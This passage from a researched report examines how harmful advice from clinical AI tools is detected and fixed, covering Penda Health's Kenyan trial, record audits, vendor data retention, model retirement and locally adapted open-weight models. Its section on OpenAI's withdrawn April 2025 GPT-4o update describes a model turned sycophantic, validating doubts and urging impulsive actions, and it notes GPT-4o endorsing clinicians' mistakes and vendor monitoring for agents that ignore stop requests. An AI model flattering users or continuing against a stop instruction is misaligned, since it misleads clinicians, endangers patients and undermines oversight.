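Nobody can now say how much each difference contributed. Penda could have found out with little effort by giving the panel the original 100 cases. An operator that plans to repeat its audits could mix a few old records into each new batch to check whether a change in results came from the advice or from the reviewers.

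### What the randomised trial found

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics of the newer tool with the coloured alerts. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

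The trial used active surveillance, which means following a defined group of patients to look for harm. Research assistants from outside Penda phoned every patient on days 3 and 14, and called again every day if a patient didn't answer. They lost track of 90 patients, less than 1 percent, whereas Penda's routine calls missed 61 percent. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or experiencing a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

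Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 percent of the patients in the tool group but only 9 percent of the rest. Because the interval includes 1, the tool may have reduced treatment failures, had no effect, or slightly increased them.

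The researchers also recorded 33 serious adverse events, made up of 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but it is easier to judge whether a wrong drug caused harm than whether a green tick did so by stopping a clinician from thinking further. Comparing the two groups doesn't depend on that judgement. Fourteen patients in the tool group had a serious adverse event, compared with 17 in the other group. With so few events, the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to nearly double the odds of such an event with the tool.

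A comparison with the trial suggests that spontaneous reporting misses many deaths. If patients in the earlier quality study had died at the same rate as those in the trial, about 25 would have died within two weeks, whereas the safety reports covered two deaths. The two groups of patients differed, and most of those deaths may have had nothing to do with the care they received. But no one can investigate whether bad advice contributed to a death without knowing that the patient died.

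The family physicians also read 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2 percent) as unsafe or inappropriate, 31 of them somewhat and 11 plainly. By the end of the quality study, about 35 percent of visits with visible alerts began with a red one. If that share held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, 140,000 visits would begin with a red alert. Even with only one red alert per visit, a 4.2 percent rate would mean nearly 5,900 questionable alerts a year, and a system that detects problems only after serious harm would miss almost all of them.

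This review can't be compared directly with the 7.8 percent from the older tool, because the review left out every yellow and green response. It could show how often the model raised a bad alarm, but not how often it reassured a clinician who was about to make a mistake.

During the trial, a configuration error in the record system also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits before the error was corrected. Agweyu and colleagues report that the correction was prompt but don't say who noticed the problem. Because people in a trial have a reason to check who has access, a similar error in an ordinary clinic might go unnoticed for much longer, whether it turned the tool on for the wrong users or off for the right ones.

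### How much harm a clean result can hide

Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in the tool group. The risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560 patients, which is the upper 95% confidence limit under the rule of three.

If each patient has the same small risk, *p*, of serious harm from the tool, the chance that none of *n* patients is seriously harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small risks this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A risk above about 3/*n* would produce at least one case more than 95 percent of the time, so if there are no cases among *n* patients, the highest plausible risk is about 3/*n*.

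For 4,693 patients, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, that means the tool could seriously harm up to about 256 patients, though the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that reviewers would have recognised every case. If they would have recognised only half, the limit doubles to about 512 a year.

Penda's first audit found no harmful replies among 99, but by the same rule the true rate could still have been 3 percent. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 visits between July and September 2024, so a 3 percent rate would have meant about 1,100 harmful replies.

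Researchers would need 30,000 patients without a single case to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. Penda sees that many in about a month, but someone would have to follow up with every patient and judge every hospital admission.

Comparing two groups takes even more patients, because some people become seriously ill whatever the clinician does. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that finding a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years. The researchers and their partners decided against extending the trial,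 and GPT-4o would have been badly out of date by the end of an extension.

So a trial of this size can rule out a disaster, but not rare harm that would still hurt hundreds of people in a large service. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool's recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Her account fits the review of red alerts quite well. But a clinician would also honestly say this about a tool that seriously harmed one patient in 2,000. At five or six patients an hour, it might take her months to see one such case, and she might not recognise it.

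### Language models as record reviewers

All of these audits can cover only as many records as doctors have time to read, so one alternative is to have another language model read them. Korom and colleagues tried this with two more OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which received the same instructions as the 108 doctors.

The models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. Two doctors' treatment scores were within one point of each other 67 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1's were within one point of a doctor's 76 percent of the time. On whether there was a treatment error, agreement was 0.22 between two doctors and 0.35 between GPT-4.1 and a doctor, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For investigations, GPT-4.1 did marginally worse than a second doctor.

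This doesn't show that the models were more accurate than the doctors. A reviewer who applies one standard consistently will tend to agree with each of several inconsistent people more often than those people agree with one another, even if the standard is somewhat wrong. Agreement of 0.35 is also still poor. A clinic that disciplined a clinician or withdrew a model because of one such rating would often be acting on random error. Averages over thousands of records are more trustworthy, if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

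The language models that graded the notes may have overestimated the tool's benefit. The tool cut treatment errors by 21.5 percent based on GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1 percent based on o3's, but by 12.7 percent based on doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians with alerts had been writing notes that would satisfy one language model, and another language model then graded them. Models from the same company may also share gaps in their knowledge. If GPT-4o lacks the information that a drug is unsuitable in Kenya, GPT-4.1 may lack it too and approve the mistake. Using a reviewer from a different developer should reduce that risk, but probably won't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

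*Large language models for automatable real-world performance monitoring* reports a test of a narrower task in a much wealthier setting, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. The network used a diagnostic system from Ada Health. To measure the system's accuracy, reviewers first had to decide which visits were suitable for the comparison and then match the clinicians' diagnoses to the system's list of conditions. Doctors and GPT-5 both did this for 498 visits.

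GPT-5 was very good at the matching. Among the 347 visits that both GPT-5 and the doctors considered suitable, it chose the same condition as the doctors in 93.6 percent and a clinically plausible alternative in another 3.5 percent. It was worse at selecting visits. The published figures imply that it rejected 38 of the 385 visits the doctors had accepted and accepted 38 of the 113 they had rejected. These disagreements matter for safety monitoring because the odd, incomplete records that are hardest to classify may also be the ones in which something went wrong.

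Neither test measured how well a model finds harmful advice, so nobody should yet rely on one to do it alone. A model could still reduce the number of replies doctors need to read. Suppose it flagged 80 percent of harmful replies and 10 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 replies, 78 of them harmful, it would flag 62 harmful replies and 92 harmless ones. Doctors would then read 154 replies instead of 1,000 and miss 16 harmful ones. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies to find out whether the model was missing harmful ones.

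Computing costs are unlikely to be an obstacle. In the trial, the model cost about 4 US cents per patient. If a reviewing model cost the same, checking all of Penda's 400,000 visits would cost about $16,000 a year, not including pay for the doctors and engineers. A reviewing model can't recover information that nobody wrote down, and neither could the academic doctors who worked from notes for Abaluck and colleagues in Kano.

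### Clinics with paper records and no quality team

Penda has had electronic records since 2017, and has a call centre and staff whose job is to look for errors. A rural health centre may have only a paper register and one overworked nurse. Some of Penda's methods would still work there, but the ones that cover every visit would not.

| Method | What it depends on at Penda | What a clinic with paper records could do |
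|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | A quality team that reads every report | Keep an incident book, if a supervisor reads it |
| Thumbs-down button | Software that stores the rating | Use one if the model runs in an app that saves its replies |
| Follow-up calls | A call centre and patients' phone numbers | Phone a few of the sickest patients |
| Alert logs and silent running | Electronic notes that reach the model automatically | Nothing comparable |
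| Record audit | The notes before and after the advice, and the reply | Compare saved replies with the register |
| Sitting in on visits | Staff time | The same, during supervision visits |

When health workers type or phone in questions to a language model, the company that runs the service can store every question and answer. But if the clinic records treatment in a paper register, the company can't see whether the worker followed the advice, and the clinic may have no copy of what the model recommended. Someone has to match the company's records to the register before an audit can begin.

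Sitting in on visits is the most practical of these methods, and it works well for faults that affect many visits. A supervisor would notice slow replies or a broken alert within a morning. Catching bad advice depends more on chance. If 7.8 percent of replies are harmful, a supervisor who watches 20 visits has about an 80 percent chance of being present for at least one. For the failures that the Kenyan panel considered major, the chance is about 40 percent. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,560, it is about 1 percent. The supervisor also has to recognise the mistake, and may have no more training than the person being watched.

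Clinics could be more likely to detect safety failures if they pooled their findings, but each would need to keep usable records. Health workers could start inexpensively by writing the model's main recommendation in the register, beside the treatment actually given. A district doctor could then read 100 entries from several clinics at each visit. Finding nothing wrong would rule out harmful recommendations in 1 in 10 patient visits, but not in 1 in 50.

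## How failures are found and fixed in vendor-managed services

Suppose the district doctor finds an entry in which the model recommended a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. If the clinic uses a vendor-managed service, the doctor can't examine the model to find out why. The vendor can, but it probably doesn't know that anything went wrong. Penda's vendor, OpenAI, developed the model itself, but cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out models that other companies trained.

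### What the vendor can see

Penda's record software sends text to GPT-4o and receives replies through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the notes Penda sends contain no patient identifiers. This protects patients' privacy, but it means OpenAI can't connect a reply to a patient who was later hospitalized unless Penda supplies the link.

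Under its current data terms, OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default, in logs meant for detecting abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after processing a request. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data, including harmful replies given in a clinic, unless the customer agrees.

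Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to find clinical errors. The Kenyan panel reviewed records dated July to September 2024. Under the default setting, OpenAI would have deleted its last copies of the model's replies in those records around the end of October, three months before Penda advertised for panel members. The review was possible because Penda had kept its own copies.

Rules about where data is stored can further limit the records a vendor keeps. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including India, but none are in Africa. An Indian operator that chooses storage in India must also have approval for a setting that keeps its prompts and replies out of the abuse logs. The setting improves confidentiality but leaves OpenAI with less to examine if a doctor complains.

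| Information | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The notes and the model's reply | Yes, if its software saves them | For up to 30 days by default |
| What the clinician did next | Yes, if the clinician recorded it | Only if later notes reach the model |
| What happened to the patient | Sometimes, from return visits and phone calls | Only if the operator passes it on |
| Changes to the model | Only what the vendor announces | Yes |
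| The model's internals | No | Yes |

OpenAI learned more than this about Penda's patients because it took part in the 2025 study, an arrangement that ordinary API customers do not have. Its staff helped analyse follow-up calls, safety reports and doctors' ratings, but only for patients who had agreed to let their data be used in research.

### What the vendor looks for, and how to report a harmful answer

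OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its usage policies. A nurse who asks about a sick child and gets an answer with the wrong dose has not broken any policy, so a search for misuse is unlikely to flag the conversation.

The company's newest monitoring system has the same emphasis. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look across related requests for people who repeatedly probe the model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as research. The checks can also look for AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. When the system finds something, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The customer investigates from its own records and can choose to share them with OpenAI.

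OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a team on call at all hours for security incidents. The API data terms include no similar commitment for clinical errors. They explain how to ask the sales team for a different retention setting, but give no procedure for reporting a harmful medical answer and no deadline for responding to one. They mention a healthcare addendum to the contract only in connection with protected health information. A large customer may have negotiated better terms privately.

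Customers also raise problems on OpenAI's public developer forum. One thread, active in June 2026, included a report that a voice model had become worse in languages other than English compared with a version from the previous October. This would matter to a phone service for health workers in northern Nigeria, but its staff would have to come across the thread to learn of the report.

An operator that complains should send its full record of the case and the results of running the same request several times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated questions to an unchanged version of a model and found that it contradicted itself 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. If a dangerous reply appears once in 20 attempts,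 an engineer who tries the request once will probably not see it.

### Repairs to the prompt, the software and the model

Many faults can be fixed without the vendor. In the first weeks of Penda's newer tool, the model raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. An operator can correct that by adding a sentence about local practice to the prompt. The tool also replied slowly and sometimes ran inconsistently, and those problems were the responsibility of whoever maintained the record software.

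A gap in the model's medical knowledge is harder to fix. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise that a drug is unsafe in the first trimester, Penda can add a warning about that drug to the prompt, but it can't correct the model itself. Such warnings help only Penda's patients, and only with drugs Penda already knows the model gets wrong. They may also make the model too cautious in other cases, so someone should rerun old cases after each change to the prompt.

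The operator can start looking for the faulty part by checking the saved request. If a line of the notes is missing from it, the record software probably dropped that line. If the request is complete, staff can run it again with a different prompt and then with a different model. A mistake that persists across several prompts but disappears with another model probably comes from the original model. This process requires an engineer, a clinician who knows the right answer, and a vendor that still offers the version that failed, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

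### Fixed versions, automatic updates and retirement

Vendors usually give each version of a model its own name, often with a date. Penda's 2025 study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A customer that requests a dated version should keep getting the same model until the vendor retires it.

Other model names are switched to newer models over time. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model, so any software using that name changed models without the customer doing anything. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead for services in regular use. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name of this kind. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

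A fixed version protects a clinic from that kind of surprise, but only for a while. OpenAI's retirement schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give these dates:

| Version | Date of notice | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 versions) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
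| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave only three months for GPT-4o, and its schedule includes no reason. Someone objected on the developer forum, but the thread had 200 views and no replies by mid-November.

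Anthropic's system starts rejecting requests for a model on its retirement date. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a copy of Microsoft's documentation instead shows automatic upgrades for standard customers starting on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before that version's retirement. Engineers can easily detect a rejected request, but if the record software handles the rejection badly, the clinician may see no alert and assume that the model found no problem. After an automatic upgrade, the clinician still gets alerts, but they come from a model that nobody at the clinic has tested.

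Small operators can easily miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but tells those who use its models through a cloud company to check the dates themselves, because Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of their services.

When a model is retired, operators also lose local work stored with the vendor. OpenAI switches off customers' fine-tuned versions on the same day as the original model. Its self-service fine-tuning system is already closed to new customers, and existing customers can no longer start new training there from 6 January 2027. Its tools for storing prompts and running test questions closed on 30 November 2026, so an operator that relied on them had to move its prompts and tests only six weeks before it lost GPT-4o.

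An investigation can also fail because the model has been retired. If an audit in February 2027 finds a dangerous reply from the previous summer, the operator normally won't be able to rerun the August 2024 version that produced it, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to reopen access some day, but acknowledges that researchers currently lose access to models they need for comparisons.

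Even a model version identified by its release date may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a non-medical experiment with the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In May 2026, the effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight. The researchers checked the procedure and the model name and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment, so the result doesn't prove that vendors alter fixed versions, but it does give operators a reason to keep testing them.

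### How much medical answers change

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024, selecting "GPT-4" both times. The score rose from 88.0 to 93.7 percent with multiple-choice options and from 68.1 to 81.7 percent without them. OpenAI doesn't disclose its changes to the model behind that label, so the researchers couldn't tell what caused the improvement.

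The better average seems to include some new mistakes. The multiple-choice score rose by 11 questions, with a p-value of 0.027 on a test that looks only at questions whose result changed. Those figures fit 16 wrong answers becoming right and five right answers becoming wrong. The researchers asked each question once, so chance may explain some of the changes in both directions. (They also report a p-value of 1.00 for the questions without options. That must be an error, because a net gain of 26 correct answers out of 191 would be significant however the individual changes fell.)

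Changes in narrower areas of medicine have been less encouraging. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares the answers chatbots gave to 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some answers moved closer to the guidelines and others moved away. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, ChatGPT answered 47 of 51 two-option questions correctly at first, 46 after 15 days and 50 after 180 days. Its multiple-choice results peaked at 15 days and had fallen below their starting level by day 180. A clinic that tested only one type of question could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

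A new model version may also respond differently to health workers. *IatroBench* (2026) measures clinical information that models leave out. In a small exploratory comparison, GPT-4o gave worse responses to people who wrote as patients than to those who wrote as doctors. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, people who wrote as doctors got the worse responses, because the models sometimes returned an empty reply. The samples are too small to show a trend, but a clinic moving its tool from GPT-4o has reason to check for empty replies.

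It should also check that its software can still read the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test that gave programming tasks to successive Claude models. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for only code, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. At Penda, a similar change in format could stop the red alerts from appearing, even if the model's advice was good.

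OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers to test a replacement model before they switch. An operator with saved notes can send the same cases to both versions and have doctors read the pairs of replies that differ. This takes less reading than comparing separate random samples, where doctors would have to read about 260 replies from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the share of harmful replies, from 7.8 to 15.6 percent. To detect a rise to 10 percent, they would have to read about 2,600 from each.

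A trial large enough to measure harm to patients would take longer than the 29 months that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted.

The operator's checking tools can go wrong too. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that GPT-4's judgements about patients' follow-up calls differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. An operator that uses a language model to review records could mistake a change in that model for a change in care. Written answer keys can also need correcting. In October 2026, the answer on acute rheumatic fever in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, had to be corrected to match the current guideline.

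### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best documented example of central correction is from April 2025, when OpenAI released a faulty update and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of sound advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

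OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly noticed problems, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI's staff had concluded from these reports and their own monitoring that something was wrong. That night they changed the company's standing instructions to the model to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time and that free users got the previous version back before paying users.

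OpenAI released the new model because its test results were good and a small group of users had liked it, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI now thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

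OpenAI's account covers GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Penda's tool used a dated version through the API, so the update should not have reached it. The update would have affected a nurse who typed questions into ChatGPT that weekend, and any clinic software using a model name that pointed to ChatGPT's latest version, as "chat-latest" now does.

Four or five days is very fast, but it is a poor guide to how long a clinical error would last, because anyone can recognise flattery and half a billion people were in a position to complain. An update that made advice on childhood pneumonia slightly worse in Kinyarwanda would affect far fewer people, most of whom couldn't tell that the advice was worse.

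Even sycophancy might go unnoticed in a clinic. At Penda, GPT-4o already sometimes endorsed clinicians' mistakes. If an update made it do so more often, clinicians would see more green signals and probably click thumbs-down less, and Penda's left-in-red rate would improve. Of Penda's routine measures, only an audit of the replies would be likely to reveal the problem.

### What the large programmes have published

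OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) sets a target of reaching 1,000 African clinics by 2028. GeekWire reports that its AI tools will help with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and provide medical information in local languages. OpenAI promises to learn openly and to judge the programme by what improves care. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how a clinic should report a harmful answer, who will investigate it or whether anyone will publish the findings.

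Anthropic's three-year agreement with Rwanda, signed in February 2026, covers cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality, among other things. It gives government developers access to Claude, training and credits, and Anthropic stresses local autonomy over how Rwanda introduces the technology. In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation describes a framework for matching the company's support to national priorities. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any incident reporting, though the two sides may have agreed on unpublished rules.

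A separate US$200 million programme that Anthropic announced with the Gates Foundation in May 2026 comes closer. Its planned benchmarks and evaluation frameworks are meant to help governments and researchers understand how AI systems perform on healthcare tasks. These could help a ministry choose a model or test a replacement, but they won't record what happened to a patient in a particular clinic.

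The Gates Foundation alone is committing at least US$1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Auditing would be a tiny part of budgets like these. Rutunda and colleagues paid doctors in Rwanda US$9.17 per assessment. At that rate, having them read 1,469 replies would cost about US$13,500, less than 0.03 percent of Horizon 1000's US$50 million. Even if each full record took five times as long to read, the audit would cost about US$67,000.

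Vendors have also started selling healthcare products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers its clinician version of ChatGPT free to verified medical professionals in the United States. A clinic in Nairobi that builds its own tool on the general API has to arrange its own clinical testing and monitoring.

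### One repair for every clinic

Vendors have a good case for central control. OpenAI's staff could compare training runs, identify likely causes and restore an older model for hundreds of millions of people, which no clinic could have done. In a country with few machine-learning engineers, it makes sense to rely on a company that employs many. Every customer on the affected service gets the repair, including a health centre that never knew about the fault.

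Central monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single site would see. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that health organisations monitor what a model does, such as summarising or reasoning, across all the places they use it. This should expose rare errors and shared weaknesses sooner, but responses to each department would be slower and less tailored. A vendor could do the same across its customers, but only if it looked for clinical errors and the customers sent it their outcomes. A clinic under Zero Data Retention has chosen, often for good reasons, not to let the vendor look for these errors in its data.

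The same central control can spread a fault. If 1,000 clinics that each see 50 patients a day receive a bad update, and the vendor takes four days to reverse it, the model will have advised on 200,000 visits by then. Operators can reduce this risk by using dated versions and testing each new one first, either in a few clinics or by running it silently beside the old one. The time they have for testing is limited if the vendor retires the old version.

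Small customers also have little influence over when a vendor withdraws a model, because a chain of 16 clinics can't protest on the scale that ChatGPT's users can. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it introduced GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI reversed the decision after users protested, and by 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

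An operator can threaten to switch vendors, but the threat is credible only if the operator has kept its own prompts, test cases and records of past failures. Without them, it cannot know whether another vendor's model would be safer.

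## How failures are found and fixed in locally adapted open-weight models

An operator that downloads an open-weight model can largely ignore the retirement dates vendors set for hosted models. But each local adaptation, whether further training, compression, added guidelines or a new prompt, can introduce a failure that the original developer has never seen and won't hear about unless someone reports it.

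### One method with two opposite results

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes how HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on pregnancy and vaccination, adapted two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It trained one on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health and the other on more than 9,000 about vaccination. HelpMum used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged, and so needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model. The team then merged each set of extra parameters into its copy of the model.

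Two Nigerian doctors compared each adapted model with the original Llama on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the adapted maternal health model in 78 percent of cases and flagged half as many critical issues. The adapted vaccination model did worse than the original, with nearly three times as many critical issues and five times as many safety concerns. With only 100 questions, the fivefold rise may come from a small number of answers, but the doctors' average ratings for this model were also 5.2 percent lower.

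Ajibade and colleagues blame the training data. About a third of the maternal health material came from guides compiled by a doctor. The vaccination set had no doctor-compiled material, and GPT-4o generated about 89 percent of the set from health agency websites. The vaccination set was also a quarter the size, so the study can't show whether the problem was the data's quality or its quantity.

The team read the error figures for both models as signs of stable training, and nothing in the training logs would have stopped a release. The problem came to light only when the doctors rated the answers. This test had weaknesses, since both doctors are co-authors and language models wrote the questions. But it was cheap, as the 800 ratings would have cost about US$7,300 at the US$9.17 per assessment that Rutunda and colleagues paid in Rwanda.

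### What to retest after each change

| Change | What it can alter | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Medical knowledge, and skills missing from the new data | Old and new subjects, and the reply format that the software needs |
| Compression | Accuracy, and behaviour on a particular chip | The compressed file on the device that clinics will use |
| Local guidelines | Which facts the model relies on | The same questions with and without the guidelines |
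| A new prompt | When the model answers, refers or refuses | Past failures and a random sample, in every language in use |

Further training can damage skills that nobody meant to change. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest work of the Meditron project, led by the Swiss university EPFL. The researchers trained six general models on the same set of about 534,000 medical examples. The largest, Apertus-70B, improved from 48.4 to 54.6 percent on average over five medical benchmarks. But four of the six models lost 17.6 to 31.4 points on an instruction-following test. In a clinic, a model like that might give better medical advice but omit the "refer now" label that the software has to read. Two models omitted that label in the Nigerian test by Gabriel and colleagues.

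Some of the medical gains also came from longer answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, Apertus-70B's score rose from 39.4 to 49.3 percent, but only from 35.7 to 40.3 percent after an adjustment for length. The model did improve, but a busy nurse would have to read longer answers to benefit.

Google's medical model, MedGemma, also had mixed results. According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, medical training raised the small 4B version's score on American exam questions from 50.7 to 64.4 percent but lowered its score on questions about patient records from 70.9 to 67.6 percent. The card's one African test, AfriMed-QA, used only 25 questions, and the small model answered 12 correctly before medical training and 13 after.

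Compression mostly means storing each parameter less precisely. Google's *Frequently asked questions* gives the memory needed to load MedGemma's larger 27B version as 46.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 21 GB at 4 bits. For the 4B version, the figures are 6.4 and 3.4 GB, so the compressed model could fit in a good phone's memory.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) has the best measurements of how compression affects medical answers. It tested an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs Google's Gemma 4 E4B, compressed to 4 bits, on an Android phone. Changing the precision barely affected the scores. Model size mattered much more. A 30-billion-parameter model on a server scored about five times as high on HealthBench. The main drawback of cheap hardware may therefore be that it limits users to small models.

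Compression and phone hardware can still cause faults that average scores hide. On the phone's graphics chip, Gemma's output deteriorates once the text exceeds about 5,000 tokens, so the app limits text to 4,096 tokens and uses the main processor by default. A server test could easily have missed this because the software and chip are different. Ren did most of the testing on a server but repeated 369 short-answer questions and a sample of 150 HealthBench conversations on the phone, where the model did at least as well as on the server. Running all 1,209 conversations on the phone would have taken about 12 hours.

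The assistant searches 87 guideline documents and gives the model the three most relevant passages. On average, these passages did not improve the model's answers, although the answers were specific where the documents covered the question and vague where they didn't. The citations may also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggested.

Rewriting the prompt made the biggest difference. With the original prompt, the model answered about a third of questions with advice to see a doctor, which is of little use to a midwife working alone. The new prompt cut this to about 3 percent and roughly doubled the correct guidance in the answers, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. An earlier version also had a Swahili prompt, but Ren withdrew it because nobody had evaluated the assistant in Swahili, its intended users' main language.

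Evidence on whether local training closes the language gap is thin. PATH reports that further training on medical text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil improved accuracy by up to 15 percent in small pilots. It also reports that GPT-4o performs 12 to 20 percentage points worse on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages. Translation may be an alternative to retraining. In *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, passing the text through another language consistently restored performance, but doctors still had to edit 98.7 percent of the 150 records they reviewed.

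### Tracing a wrong answer

If a midwife reports that the Zanzibar assistant gave the wrong rule for withholding magnesium sulphate, a drug for seizures in pregnancy, an engineer can check whether the right guideline passage was in the collection, whether the search found it and whether the model's answer misstated it. Every guideline passage in the app carries its source, page number and a code computed from its text, which makes these checks possible. The engineer can then put the same question to the uncompressed model, and then to the version from before any local training. If the error appears only after one of these changes, that change is probably the cause.

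A vendor's customer can vary the prompt and sometimes the model version, but can't take the model apart in this way. Investigators can also return to a frozen local copy a year later. Its replies may still vary slightly, because a busy server groups requests differently between runs, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found.

If the model itself is at fault, the team may want to check what it was trained on. They can do this with MeditronFO, whose training data and code are public. EPFL points out that many models marketed as open come without either. MedGemma is one of them, so a local team can show that it gives a wrong dose but can't search its training data for the reason.

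If clinics share a server, a corrected prompt can reach all of them the same day. If the model runs on phones, the team has to update each phone separately, often in places where mobile data is expensive. The records also stay on the phones. The Zanzibar assistant sends no questions off the device, which protects patients' privacy, but only the midwife will see a wrong answer unless the app saves it and someone collects it.

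Nobody yet knows how often that would happen, because Ren's planned field test could not go ahead. All the published results come from benchmarks, and a language model marked the open-ended answers. Its marks matched doctors' judgments 84 percent of the time when the doctors had judged that an answer met a criterion, but only 68 percent of the time when they had judged that it didn't, so it missed about a third of the failings that doctors saw.

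### Jacaranda Health's helpdesk

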